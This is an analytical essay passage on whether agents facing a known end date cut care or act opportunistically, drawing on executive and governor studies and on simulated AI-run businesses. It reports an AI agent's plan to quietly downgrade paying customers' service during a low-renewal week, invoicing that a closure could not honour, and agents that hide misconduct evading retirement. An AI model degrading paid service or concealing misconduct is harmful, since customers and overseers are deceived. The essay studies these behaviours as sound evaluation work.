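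Other studies that follow firms or executives over time do find cuts. In *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) studied executives who developed a serious illness, or whose close relative fell ill or died. The researchers could not predict these events from the characteristics they observed, and these executives left office sooner than others. Before they left, their firms held back both R&D and capital spending. Firms' hiring preferences cannot easily explain that result. But illness and grief also leave people with less energy for new projects, so shorter career horizons may not explain the whole cut.

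Belenzon, Shamshur and Zarutskie (2019), in *CEO's Age and the Performance of Closely Held Firms*, followed owner-managed private firms in three Western European countries. As the chief executive aged, investment, sales growth and profitability fell, but the firm became more likely to survive. Firms age along with their owners, and an older firm may have fewer good projects left. Neglect is also an unlikely explanation, given the better chance of survival. The owners may instead have become more cautious with their own money.

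Cazier's finding removes much of the support for the claim that executives routinely cut research before they retire. It does not show that they never do, and Lammertink reports that Cazier accepts this. His result may differ from that of Aktas and colleagues because a board gets much more warning of an ordinary retirement than of an illness. With years to prepare, it can change the executive's pay or involve a successor in the decisions.

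### Correcting for firms that drop out of the data

An observer can follow a firm only while it stays in the data, and some kinds of firm close sooner than others. Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, devised a well-known correction for this. They wanted to estimate how much output plants got from their labour and capital (buildings and equipment), and to use the unexplained output as a measure of each plant's productivity.

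Closures distort the estimate because a large firm can survive a bad year that would close a small one. Yasar, Raciborski and Poi (2008), in *Production function estimation in Stata using the Olley and Pakes method*, explain that a firm with more capital expects greater future profits, so it has more reason to stay open. Suppose many firms, some large and some small, all had a productivity score of 50 last year, and this year each firm's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70. All the large firms stay open, but the small ones close if they score below 50. The large firms then average 50 and the surviving small ones average 60. Capital seems to make firms 10 points less productive, but it only kept the weaker large firms open.

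Size seems to have protected some firms in Portugal too. Carreira and Teixeira found that 4.5 per cent of the most productive fifth of manufacturers closed between 1998 and 2000. The firms that closed produced only 1.4 per cent of the group's output, so most of them must have been small. The pattern was less consistent among firms with lower productivity.

The correction has three steps:

1. **Infer productivity from investment.** Managers know how productive their firm is, but the observer does not. Firms that are doing well invest more, so if two firms have the same capital and age, the one that invests more is probably more productive. The observer uses investment as a stand-in for productivity while estimating how labour and materials affect output.
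2. **Estimate the chance of survival.** From the record of closures, the observer works out how likely a firm with a given investment, capital and age was to be open a year later.
3. **Estimate the effect of capital among the survivors.** The observer allows for each firm's earlier productivity and its chance of survival. A firm that survived against the odds probably had a lucky year, and the calculation removes that expected luck before it credits anything to capital.

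In the example, the small firms had a 50 per cent chance of survival, and those that survived scored 10 points more than they had the year before. The last step subtracts those 10 points, which removes the false disadvantage of capital. Simply comparing each firm with its own past would not remove it. Yasar and colleagues point out that fixed effects account for unseen differences in productivity only if each firm's productivity never changes.

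In a 1992 working paper of the same title, Olley and Pakes reported that their method gave markedly different results from the usual methods. Productivity in the telecommunications equipment industry grew faster after deregulation, although the average plant's productivity was growing no faster than before. Capital had moved to the more productive plants, while many of the unproductive ones shrank or closed. The industry had improved partly through a change in who was left, as the website's sellers had.

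The correction often makes less difference. Yasar and colleagues applied it to 19,710 yearly records of North American companies. The estimated gain in output from 10 per cent more capital rose from roughly 1.4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. That change is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error.

The last step also has a flaw that went unnoticed for decades. *Selection Bias and Identification in Production Function Estimation* (Utamaru, 2026) describes a proof by Hahn, Liao and Ridder that the step cannot work with the usual data on capital. Researchers normally calculate a firm's capital by taking last year's figure, subtracting wear and adding investment, and the firm's chance of survival depends on the same numbers. In the example, the firms with a 50 per cent chance of survival are all small and those with a 100 per cent chance are all large. If the observer compares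 only firms with equal productivity and equal chances of survival, there are no large firms to compare with small ones, so nobody can separate the effect of capital from the effect of survival.

Utamaru's repair relies on changes in demand that arrive after a firm has committed its investment but before it decides whether to close. If a large firm loses an important customer then, its chance of survival falls while its capital stays the same. Some large firms therefore have poor odds and some small firms have good ones, so firms of different sizes can be compared again. In Japanese food processing, the repair raised the estimated gain for a 10 per cent increase in capital from about 2.6 to 3.3 per cent. Across 177 industries, the average change was small and not clearly different from zero, but it was larger where changes in demand tended to last.

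Investment can also be a misleading sign of productivity when the method is applied to exit data. A faithful manager who knows the closing date stops investing even if the business is thriving, and the method would wrongly classify that business as unproductive. The method assumes that firms decide at the start of each period whether to continue, and that those that stop leave at once. It therefore suits sudden closures better than closures that owners announce a year ahead.

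### When the best leave first

Selection can also lower average performance, because good performers often have the most offers elsewhere. Suppose the repair chain employs ten technicians. Five of them finish 10 jobs a day and five finish 6, so the average is 8. The owners announce the closure, and four of the faster technicians take jobs with a rival. The remaining six average 6.7 jobs, a fall of about 17 per cent, although each works as hard as before. Owners who see only the average could wrongly accuse the remaining staff of slacking.

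The departure of good workers can also hide bad conduct. Suppose one of the faster technicians used to get complaints about 1 per cent of her jobs, but became careless in her last month and got complaints about 3 per cent. The colleagues who stay average 4 per cent, so she still looks good compared with them even though her own complaint rate tripled.

Sometimes selection matters little. Belsie (2019) summarizes research on a 5.4 per cent rise in workers' productivity during a recession. Changes in the workforce, which would include employers dismissing weak workers and keeping good ones, accounted for only 0.68 percentage points of the rise. The workers who left were no worse than those who stayed. Most of the gain came from people working harder, though those who had already been more productive than average hardly changed. However, workers have few other offers in a recession, so the result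 may not apply to a closure in good times, when the best staff can easily leave.

Successful firms close too. In the Portuguese records, the manufacturers that closed in 1996 had on average been more productive than the survivors in four of the previous five years. Carreira and Teixeira cite American and Japanese studies that distinguish failures from "successful" closures, which were not forced by economic trouble. A dataset that mixes the two can show little difference between leavers and stayers even if the failing firms performed much worse than average.

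### Which AI systems operators retire

Sellers and executives often have some say in when they leave, but an AI system's operator usually decides when to retire it. The operator may do so because the system is old, expensive to run or badly behaved, and these reasons determine which systems end up in the retired group. Older systems probably make more mistakes throughout their service, as the careless sellers did. Expensive systems may be among the most capable, so retiring them could make the retired group look better. When an operator retires a system for misconduct, the discovery of that misconduct determines the retirement date, as it did for the bookkeeper, so the record ends with misconduct even if the system had no information about its retirement.

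Suppose an operator runs 100 AI agents that handle refunds. Thirty use an old model and mishandle 6 per cent of cases. Another five use a new model with a faulty setup and mishandle 30 per cent. The remaining 65 use the new model without the fault and mishandle 2 per cent. The operator then retires the old agents and the faulty ones. The retired agents mishandled 9.4 per cent of cases on average, nearly five times the rate of the agents still running. None of the gap can be a horizon effect, because no agent had any sign that it would be retired.

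Operators can retire a system for misconduct only if they notice it. An agent that hides its misconduct well is likely to stay in service, so agents that hide it badly may be overrepresented in the retired group, and the agents still running may look more honest than they are.

An AI agent's past behaviour can be a better guide than a person's because its underlying model stays the same unless someone changes it, but its work may change. An operator replacing a system might give routine refunds to the new one and leave the disputed ones to the old one. The old system's error rate would then rise in its last weeks even if it handled each type of case as before. The observer should compare the old system's final disputed refunds with earlier ones it handled under the same instructions and with the same tools.

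Operators could make these records far more useful by noting why they retired each system, when they made the decision and what information the system had about it. The most informative retirements are unrelated to conduct, as when a supplier withdraws a whole model on a date it set long before, because well-behaved and badly behaved agents then leave together.

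## Studies in which the end date was set from outside

Exits are most informative when the end date is exogenous, meaning it was set by something unrelated to the performance or character of whoever leaves, such as a law, an accident or a lottery.

Imagine that a city needs land for a tram line and draws lots among 200 repair chains. In January, a hundred of them learn that they must close in December. During that year, the closing chains average 55 for care on the earlier scale from 0 to 100, and the others average 71. Neither selection nor reverse causation can explain the gap, because chains that were careless or already in decline were no more likely to lose the draw. The surviving chains' average shows how the closing chains would have scored with a long horizon, which exit data normally can't show. The horizon effect is therefore about 16 points.

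The lottery does not separate how much of those 16 points is due to wind-down and how much to opportunism. The estimate also depends on the closing date affecting care only through managers' expectations. If the tram company digs up the road in March and customers stay away, care may fall for that reason instead.

Researchers can rarely assign end dates at random, so they look for laws and chance events that come close to doing so. In the main studies, a decision-maker's time or pay horizon gets shorter while the organization carries on. Because the organization continues, very little of the behaviour can be justified by the payback rule, but the studies are also a poorer guide to how closing firms behave.

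### Governors who cannot run again

A term limit forces out good and bad governors alike, but selection still affects who reaches the last term. In a state with a two-term limit, every governor in a last term has already won re-election, and voters tend to re-elect the better ones. In this case, selection makes the governors who are about to leave look good.

In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) separate effort from competence by using American states that had different term limits at different times. They use a model to decide which governors to compare. In this model, incompetent governors always fail, while competent ones succeed if they work hard and only sometimes succeed if they don't. Governors work hard only if they can run again, and voters re-elect only those who succeed.

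With invented figures, suppose half of new governors are competent, and that a competent governor who takes it easy succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the rewards of office are large enough to make hard work worthwhile, the success rates are:

- First term, cannot run again: 50% × 60% = 30%
- First term, can run again: 50% × 100% = 50%
- Second term, cannot run again: 100% × 60% = 60%

Data from only a state with a two-term limit would show success rising from 50 to 60 per cent in the last term, even though every governor had stopped working hard. Comparing first-term governors who can run again with those who cannot shows that success is 20 points lower when there is no election ahead.

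Fourteen states, many of them in the South, replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit between 1965 and 1992. Alt and colleagues analysed up to 686 yearly records from these states between 1950 and 2000. They counted low taxes and spending as signs of good performance, because earlier research had found that voters punish governors who raise them quickly.

| | First-term governors who can run again | Second-term governors who cannot run again |
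|---|---|---|
| Compared with | First-term governors who cannot | First-term governors who cannot |
| What differs | Facing re-election | Having won re-election, and experience |
| State spending per person | 5% lower | 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | 4% lower | 3% lower |
| State's borrowing cost | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher, not clearly different from zero |

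These results could explain why an effect found by the economists Besley and Case faded when they added later years to their data. They had found that governors who could not run again taxed and spent more. Most of those governors were in their only term in the early years, while most in the later years had won re-election. Alt and colleagues argue that the re-elected governors' greater competence hid their loss of effort.

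The estimates are reliable only if nothing else improved government in these states around the time of the reform. States did not change their laws at random, and a state might, for example, have relaxed its limit to keep an unusually good governor. Alt and colleagues repeated the analysis without the governors who were in office when the law changed, and most of the effects became larger. The new law might also have attracted better candidates, but governors' previous political experience rose by less than two years, which could be due to chance.

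A more general improvement in government is harder to rule out. Governors who could run again and governors in a second term both served after the reform, while nearly all the governors they are compared with served before it. Anything that made government better at that time would raise the figures in both columns of the table by the same amount, and the two columns are very similar. Alt and colleagues adjusted for each state's trend, for income and for party competition, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

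They also compared five states with two-term limits to six without limits, which avoids the problem of reform dates. Borrowing costs were about 0.12 percentage points higher under second-term governors who could not run again than under those who could. Taxes were about 3 per cent higher, though the evidence was weaker, and the differences in spending and growth could have been due to chance. The evidence for a horizon effect is therefore reasonably good for borrowing costs and less certain for the rest.

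A real horizon effect on taxes need not be opportunism. Smart and Sturm point out in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that politicians with less to gain from re-election may follow their own convictions more closely. A governor who always wanted better schools may raise taxes openly once she no longer needs taxpayers' votes. Smart and Sturm show that voters can even benefit, because honest behaviour in the first term helps them identify politicians who disagree with them. Corruption is a much clearer measure of opportunism than taxes. Ferraz and Finan, cited by Alt and colleagues, found less corruption among Brazilian mayors who could run again.

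### Executives after an illness or a death in the family

Illness can shorten a career without anyone having planned it. Aktas and colleagues studied chief executives of American companies between 1992 and 2015. They searched news reports, found 82 serious illnesses and family deaths, and kept 60. In 29 cases the executive was ill, in 29 a close relative died, and in two a relative was ill. They left out 16 executives whom the firm had replaced by the following year, because there was no later period to study, although these executives probably had the shortest horizons.

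The researchers matched each firm with another of similar size, profitability and market valuation, and followed both for up to three years before and after the event. Relative to the matched firms, they found these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Capital spending | Down by 1.8% of the firm's assets, from about 6.5% |
| R&D | Down by 0.75% of assets, from about 3.1% |
| Dividends and share buybacks | Up by 2.5% of assets |
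| Return on assets (yearly profit as a share of assets) | Up by about 1 percentage point |
| One-year stock return | Up by about 10 percentage points |

In a 2019 draft, Aktas and colleagues interpreted this as better policy, reasoning that an executive with less time left has less reason to protect favourite projects or hoard cash, so the firm stops wasting money and returns it to shareholders. They found no clear increase in executives' pay or in the use of accruals to raise reported profits. In the version published in 2021, they reported that pay had fallen, and they attributed the better results to a likely "internal tournament", in which other managers compete for a job that may soon be vacant. If so, some of the gain came from the executive's rivals rather than from a change in the executive's own motives.

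The rise in profitability is weak evidence for either version. Firms normally charge R&D against profit in the year they spend the money, so cutting R&D by 0.75 per cent of assets raises that year's pre-tax profit by the same amount. Much of the 1-point improvement could therefore come directly from the spending cut, and would have appeared even if the executive had cancelled a valuable drug.

The cuts in spending may also be partly a return to normal. Before the event, these firms were investing far more than their matches, and firms with unusually high spending often cut back anyway. When the researchers matched firms on their position a year earlier, the initial gap in capital spending largely disappeared and the cut shrank from 1.8 to 1.2 per cent of assets. A return to normal can therefore explain only part of the cut.

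A shorter horizon probably did not cause all of the rest, either. The events reduced the time an executive had left in office by only about five months on average, with remaining time capped at five years. That loss seems too small to explain a cut of more than a quarter in capital spending, although sick people may expect to leave sooner than they do. The researchers also divided the executives into two groups by how much longer they could have expected, before the event, to stay. Those with more years to lose should have changed their plans more, but R&D fell by about 0.7 per cent of assets in both groups. Grief, tiredness or caution could have affected both groups equally.

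The rise in the stock price is better evidence, because investors care about later profits too. But the researchers followed firms for at most three years and stopped when the executive left, and many research projects take longer than that to succeed or fail. The study gives good reason to doubt that these executives enriched themselves, but it cannot show that their cuts were wise.

If the cuts were wise, investment can be a misleading measure of care. Suppose a faithful manager would invest $100 million a year however long she expected to stay. An executive who expects to stay invests $110 million, including $10 million on a project meant mainly to make him look good. After falling ill, he drops the project and invests $100 million. The earlier formula would count the $10 million fall as opportunism, although his conduct has improved. The formula works only for measures where more is better,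 such as whether customers receive the repairs they paid for.

### Stock options that vested early

A change in accounting rules shortened executives' pay horizons without affecting their health or requiring them to leave. Stock options let an executive buy shares at a fixed price, so they are worth more when the share price rises. She usually cannot use them until they vest, three to five years after she receives them, so she has a reason to care about the firm's value in later years.

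In December 2004, American standard-setters adopted FAS 123-R, a rule that made firms count options as a cost in their accounts. It applied even to old, unvested options, but firms could avoid that charge by letting them vest immediately. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 firms that did so. At these firms, chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options fell by 78 per cent.

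Firms that chose early vesting may have differed from those that did not, so Ladika and Sautner used the timing of the rule, which took effect in each firm's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Firms whose financial years ended between June and December had to act in 2005 to avoid the charge, while those with years ending between January and May could wait until 2006. Most firms had chosen their year-end long before anyone proposed the rule.

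Economists call a date like this an instrument, meaning something that changes the cause under study but has no other connection with the result. Suppose 20 of every 100 firms with late year-ends let options vest ahead of schedule in 2005, compared with 10 of every 100 with early year-ends. If the late group invested $1 million less per firm, that is $100 million less per 100 firms. The date led only ten more firms to let options vest ahead of schedule, so those ten must have cut investment by an average of $10 million each.

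Using a similar method, Ladika and Sautner estimated that total investment fell by $14 million at the median firm that let options vest early. Executives whose horizons shortened more cut investment more. Their firms then reported higher profits and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the next year, the executives exercised 65 per cent more options and sold most of the shares they obtained.

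The method fails if the year-end affected investment in some other way. Many American retailers end their year in January, so a bad year for manufacturers could look like an effect of the rule. In an earlier draft of the study, Ladika and Sautner (2014) compared firms with others in the same industry and found no similar pattern in the years before the rule. Another possible problem is that some firms with late year-ends also had to start charging options against profit sooner, and might have cut investment to make up for the lower profits even if their executives' incentives had not changed.

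The estimate applies only to firms whose decision depended on the date. Boards that would change executives' pay to avoid an accounting charge may care more than most about reported profits, so early vesting might have had less effect at other firms.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen studied quarters in which shares and options vested on a schedule the firm had set years earlier. When more equity vested, growth in investment slowed by an amount equal to 11 per cent of the average investment rate. In the same quarters, analysts raised their profit forecasts and firms gave investors more optimistic guidance. But a board may time vesting to match the end of a big project, when investment would slow anyway. The accounting rule avoids this problem because boards could not have planned for it when they granted the options.

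Neither the firms nor their executives' jobs were ending, so a lack of time for the research to pay off cannot explain these cuts. The cuts could still have suited shareholders, because in Ramanan and Gong's disclosure model shareholders want less research when an executive can sell her shares early, as early vesting allows. The cuts were also visible in the accounts. To show opportunism in the sense used here, an investigator would need evidence that executives knew what the firm was giving up and kept it from the people who bought their shares.

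### British executives with large option packages

If executives cut research for personal gain, those with more to gain from a higher share price should cut more. Driver and Guedes tested this on British firms that spend heavily on R&D in *R&D and CEO departure date* (2017). They found that R&D fell before a chief executive left, but only in firms where shares and options made up an above-median part of executives' pay. They concluded that excessively strong incentives encourage opportunism.

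This seems to contradict Dechow and Sloan, who found smaller cuts where executives owned more shares. The findings may differ because large holdings can either cause or prevent a cut, depending on when the executive can sell. If cancelling a research project raises the share price by $0.50 this year but lowers it by $2 in five years, an executive who can sell a million shares now gains $500,000 by cancelling it, while one who has to keep them for five years loses $2 million.

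Unlike term limits or the accounting rule, the departures in this study were not imposed from outside. A board may dismiss an executive because research has gone badly, and the same failure may lead the firm to spend less on it. Driver and Guedes used instrumental variables to address this problem, so their result depends on those variables having no other link with R&D. They also followed firms over time, and their main results held after they adjusted for differences in corporate governance.

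Splitting firms into two groups can also make the groups seem to differ when there is little evidence that they do. Suppose R&D falls by 4 per cent in the high-option firms and 2 per cent in the others, and each estimate has a standard error (a measure of its likely error from chance) of 1.5 points. Only the 4 per cent fall is clearly different from zero. But the 2-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. To support a claim about incentives, a study has to test that difference.

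Firms that pay mostly in options may also differ in other ways. They are often young technology companies, whose research plans can depend heavily on one person. Such a company might sensibly wait for a successor before starting a large project, however the previous chief executive was paid.

### Separating opportunism from wind-down

Once researchers have isolated a horizon effect, they still need to determine how much of it a faithful manager would also have produced. They can check whether the effect grows with private gain, shrinks under oversight, disappears when a successor takes over, or lowers later value, but each of these results can also have an innocent explanation.

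#### Private gain

If two similar repair chains will close on the same date, their managers should cancel the same training courses, regardless of their pay. If the manager with the larger closing bonus cuts more, that is therefore suspicious. Executives with more to gain from early vesting made bigger cuts, which fits this pattern, and so do the bigger cuts in Driver and Guedes's study.

But a bonus can also make a manager do the right thing. A manager on a fixed salary may keep booking courses out of habit, while one who receives 5 per cent of the final cash works out that the courses are no longer worth the money. She cuts more because she is managing the closure properly. The test is more convincing when the manager gains at the owners' expense. If her bonus depends on reported profit, for example, she gains by leaving a supplier's bill out of the accounts, although the owners still have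 to pay it.

#### Oversight

Closer oversight should reduce opportunism but not orderly wind-down, which informed owners would approve of. In *R&D expenditures and CEO compensation*, Cheng (2004) studied the committees of directors who set executives' pay. Usually, changes in R&D were not clearly linked to the value of the options that committees granted. When a chief executive was near retirement, or when the firm faced a small loss or a small fall in profits, committees granted more options to executives who raised R&D and fewer to those who cut it. Cheng found no fall in R&D in either situation and concluded that the committees had prevented opportunistic cuts.

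The absence of cuts could equally mean that there was never a problem to prevent. The pattern of option grants suggests that directors were worried but does not prove they were right to be. A stronger test compares firms with good and poor oversight.

In *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee*, Liu and Liu studied 13,606 yearly records of large American firms from 1998 to 2011. Chief executives in their last two years before retirement were more likely to cut R&D if they had more power over the board, or if its directors had served for a long time. Both conditions plausibly weaken supervision. Liu and Liu also tested several other features of boards, including directors' independence and how many other boards they sat on, which makes it more likely that they found a link by chance.

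Evidence from Chinese firms is harder to explain as wind-down. Fang, He and Conyon (2018), in *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China*, studied listed companies between 2003 and 2011. They estimated how much each firm ought to spend, given its economic circumstances, and treated the excess as waste, such as needless travel and entertainment. Waste rose in a chief executive's last two years. It rose less in privately controlled firms than in state-owned ones, and less where the executive owned shares or the board was more independent.

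A faithful manager with little time left has no reason to spend more on banquets, so a rise in that spending suggests opportunism rather than an orderly wind-down. But the departures were not exogenous. If sales fall and the firm takes a year to reduce its office costs, its spending will look excessive just before the board replaces the chief executive. Fang and colleagues would then mistake the effect of a slump for waste. State-owned firms might show a larger rise in apparent excess spending because they find it harder to dismiss staff.

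The results in the early-vesting draft also fit the oversight test, because investment fell only in industries with little competition, and mainly in firms that few analysts followed. But competition can also deter an executive who does not fear scrutiny, because a firm with strong rivals may lose its customers within months if it stops investing, which leaves the executive little to gain from cutting.

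Oversight can also shrink the horizon effect by discouraging sensible cuts. A nervous manager may keep booking courses just to look loyal. Owners can reduce this by telling the manager in advance that they will accept cuts backed by a clear payback calculation.

#### Reversal by a successor

A successor has a reason to restore spending that the previous executive cut for personal gain, but will leave the cuts in place if she agrees with them. The illness study cannot show which happened, because the researchers stopped following each firm when its chief executive left. Murphy and Zimmerman found that R&D fell under successors, which counts against a simple account in which executives neglect the firm and their successors restore the spending.

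Recovery can be innocent too, if the outgoing executive had left some large projects for the successor to decide. The amounts can help distinguish postponement from neglect. Suppose a firm normally spends $50 million a year on R&D, but spends only $42 million in each of the executive's last two years. If she postponed a $16 million project, the successor may spend $66 million in the first year and then return to $50 million. If she cut routine research, spending may go straight back to $50 million. The successor could also cancel the postponed project, so minutes or emails from the time can help show what the outgoing executive intended.

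A new executive may also start expensive projects to make a mark, which would make a good predecessor look negligent. A closing business has no successor. The nearest equivalent is a buyer who takes over one of its shops or an owner who cancels the closure, and both are likely to choose the shops that were in the best condition.

#### Later value

A cut that was right for the owners should not leave them poorer in the long run. In their 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner found that firms which let options vest early underperformed the stock market by about 14 per cent over the next two years, after adjusting for risk. Together with the executives' share sales, this suggests that the short-lived rise in share prices came at later shareholders' expense.

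The 14 per cent comes from comparing these firms with the whole market, so the year-end dates do not guard it against bias as they did the investment estimates. Firms that chose early vesting may already have had poor prospects, and directors who knew this may have wanted to avoid another charge against profits. Investors might also have overvalued the shares for unrelated reasons. Comparing later returns between firms with late and early year-ends would be more persuasive. Even so, the effect of early vesting fits the tests of private gain, oversight and later value, and an innocent explanation would require several separate coincidences. The illness study points the other way, since pay fell and the stock price rose.

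For a closing business, later value means the total that people eventually receive, counting what customers, staff and lenders lost. The condition of the assets is a poor guide to this total. In the earlier upkeep model, the vans lost almost half their quality under the plan that earned the owners most. The owners' share is not enough by itself either, because charging for safety checks that never took place would raise it.

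## What experiments with AI-run businesses show so far

In a simulated business, researchers set the end date before the AI agent makes its first decision, so the agent can't bring it forward except by going bankrupt. But in most of these experiments every run ends on the same day, so there is no agent running an identical business with a later end date for comparison. An agent that changes its behaviour in the last month may be responding to the end date or to market conditions that have changed by then.

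### A company with no customers by day 420

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives AI agents control of a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising and pays for product development and customer support. Its score is the cash left at the end, so loyal customers and a good reputation are worth nothing on the last day.

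Sixteen models each ran the company three times. In its best run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with $11.3 million, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million. Sol's company grew fast, then gradually lost its customers and had none by day 420, with 80 days left.

Chen and colleagues describe this as Sol winding the customer base down, which suggests a plan. An agent following the payback rule would eventually stop paying for advertising and development and collect subscriptions until the customers left. But subscriptions renew every 30 days, so a customer who stayed past day 420 would have paid two or three more times. A faithful manager would give up those payments only if serving the customer cost more than the customer paid.

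Sol may also have lost to its competitors. In the simulator, rivals regularly raise the quality that customers expect, and the increases tend to get larger as the run goes on. Customers whose expectations are no longer met cancel at their next renewal. When the researchers removed competition in a separate test with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier. Because competition gets tougher as the end approaches, a chart of customer numbers can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of the approaching end.

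In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8's company also fell to zero customers, but midway through. A script the agent wrote on day 231 estimated that about 13,700 of the 16,000 customers who had just come up for renewal had cancelled. Opus had already shifted from pursuing growth to living off its existing customers, but with 269 days left, the end date is a poor explanation for losses that large.

The customer chart is also affected by selection, because it covers only each model's best run by final cash. Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. A single run chosen for its success is weak evidence of how Sol usually behaves near an end date.

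None of this shows that customers were harmed. Someone who cancels a subscription because it has become poor value loses little. The harm would come from bad service that customers had already paid for, which customer numbers do not measure. Sol's result could therefore reflect wind-down, a decline that would have happened anyway or a lucky choice of run, and it gives no particular reason to suspect opportunism. Wind-down becomes more likely if Sol cut advertising and development before the customers left. If it kept spending while they left, it probably lost to its rivals.

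### Fable's plan for the last five weeks

Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week. On day 469, when it had about 7,000 of them, it wrote a script to forecast its cash under a spending plan for the remaining weeks:

| Week | Operations spending | Quality level of the AI model behind the product | Customers due to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | $35,000 | 5 | 2,067 |
| 69 | $28,000 | 5 | 1,607 |
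| 70 | $28,000 | 4 | 325 |
| 71 | $14,000 | 5 | 2,300 |
| 72 | $7,000 | 5 | At least 762 |

These are planned figures, and the agent may have spent different amounts. Operations spending pays for customer support and for keeping the service running. The plan cuts it by 80 per cent. Most of the benefit of good support comes from later renewals, and few of those remained, so a cut is consistent with the payback rule.

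The cut may not have left customers badly served either. Chen and colleagues also tested a simple program that follows fixed rules without a language model, and it finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the AI agents. It would spend about $2,500 a week on operations for 7,000 customers, and even the lowest figure in Fable's plan is nearly three times that. A count of unresolved complaints in the last weeks would be better evidence than either amount.

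The change in week 70 is harder to defend. The plan moves the whole company to a cheaper, weaker AI model in the one week when hardly anyone is due to renew, then moves it back before 2,300 customers decide whether to stay. Customers in the simulator make that decision only on their billing day. The script assumes that 8 per cent of the 325 customers due to renew that week will accept the weaker product, compared with 85 per cent normally in its central forecast. By its figures, the switch saves about $138,000 in computing costs and loses about $39,000 in subscriptions. Roughly 6,000 other customers, who have already paid for the month, get a worse product for a week.

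This cut depends on who can respond to it, which is a warning sign. Whether it is opportunism depends on what the subscriptions promised. If the company sold access to the better model, the switch breaches its agreement with customers. If the terms let it change models and it announced the change, the switch is unattractive but not opportunistic.

The switch may not be a horizon effect, however. Each customer paid about $165 a month and used about $150 of computing, so the roughly 250 customers lost through the switch were worth only around $4,000 a month. Unless it damaged the company's reputation, the switch could have been profitable even with years left to run. An agent willing to make it in week 70 might also have made it in week 20. The researchers have published every action the agents took, so anyone can check.

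Customers due to renew in week 71 owe $381,470 for a month of service, but the simulation ends three to nine days later. If the company really closed on day 500, it would be selling a month's service but could supply only about six days, like the repair chain that sells a two-year warranty in October. With 85 per cent renewing, it would have to refund about $250,000. Fable's cash rose by only $43,000 between day 469 and the end, so an honest closure would have turned that gain into a loss. But the experiment's only stated rule about day 500 is that scoring stops. If the company carries on afterwards, customers will get what they paid for. Experiments that score agents on final cash need to specify whether the company closes when scoring stops, because that determines whether the invoice is honest.

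### What the 50-day version tests

Chen and colleagues also ran a version lasting only 50 days, in which no model finished with more than the $1 million it started with. They report final cash but not what the agents did in the last days.

This is a fair test of whether agents can make money quickly, but it provides little evidence about how a short horizon affects an established company. A company that runs for only 50 days spends most of that time finding its first customers. Even Fable's best 500-day run had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30, before its early spending paid off. The shorter version therefore changes the company's age as well as the time remaining. Measuring the effect of a short horizon would require giving agents the same company, with the same customers and rivals, and telling some that 50 days remain and others that 450 remain.

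If anything, the 50-day losses suggest that some agents may have invested too much for such a short life, which would be the opposite of cutting back too early.

### Letting the stock run out

The clearest case of orderly wind-down comes from a simulated market for physical goods. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) placed eight companies in one market for 500 days, each run by a different agent that could revise its decisions once a week. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its remaining stock, minus the company's starting value. Unsold stock resells for about 31 per cent of what it cost.

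On day 490 of one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set its reorder targets for all three products to zero. Over the last ten days the company bought no stock, took in $39,775 and spent $5,840. It finished with 53 unsold units, worth $817.

The delivery times support the decision. The most expensive product takes ten days to arrive, so any order placed after day 490 would come too late to sell. Each unit costs $85 and has a resale value of $26, so a late order would lose $59 a unit. The other two products take five and seven days, so a small order could still have been profitable if the company had been about to run out. But it had stock left over at the end, so it had little reason to buy more.

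The agents' instructions told them to compare the payback of an investment with the days remaining, and warned that research projects and extra capacity would count for nothing at the end. Astra's decision therefore shows that it can apply this rule when told about it. Astra also ended its runs with stock worth $1,090 on average, compared with $4,000 for a fixed-rule company that ignores the time remaining. This suggests that Astra took the end date into account, but the end date explains only part of the gap because the two companies followed different stocking policies throughout.

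Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the case after seeing the results, to illustrate how agents operate. When they recalculated every score without the resale value of stock, the ranking of agents stayed the same, but they note that this does not test how agents would behave with a different reward or horizon. Nobody has shown that Astra would have kept ordering on day 490 if the market had continued to day 1,000. However, a shop that planned to continue would normally order stock, so a horizon effect is by far the most plausible explanation.

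The other explanations fit poorly. The company was profitable and its cash was rising, so it was not in decline. The run's result was middling among Astra's 24, not an extreme one that the researchers might have picked for its oddity. Opportunism would have to harm someone, most likely a customer still waiting for an order. The simulator lets customers wait when a product is out of stock, so a complete check would include the orders outstanding on day 500.

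### Bankruptcies in the same market

Of the 216 companies in the main part of the study, 16 went bankrupt, and these exits look nothing like Astra's. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 ran only 24 companies, but nine of them went bankrupt, and its companies did worst on average. Comparing bankrupt companies with survivors therefore largely compares Doubao with the other models, which is a selection effect.

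In one case, Doubao raised the reorder targets for two products to 10,000 units each on day 105. The next day the company spent $469,372 on stock, which left it with $57. It went bankrupt on day 110 with a warehouse full of goods. DeepSeek V4 Pro bankrupted another company on day 38, three days after setting its daily development budget to $75,000 and its daily marketing budget to $63,450.

Both agents expected to continue until day 500, so the exit cannot have caused their behaviour. This is reverse causation, because a bad decision ended the business. The companies got goods and services for the money they spent, and nobody benefited from the mistake. But an observer who lined up these companies by days before exit would see spending surge at the end and might suspect looting.

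Agents in these markets have few obligations to customers that they could break. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated export business with more obligations. The agent needs official approval before it can trade in a market, faces heavy fines for trading illegally and has to answer buyers' factual questions. A false answer to a buyer is wrong however many days remain, so a rise in false answers near the end would be much easier to interpret than a fall in spending.

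### Withheld refunds in a vending business

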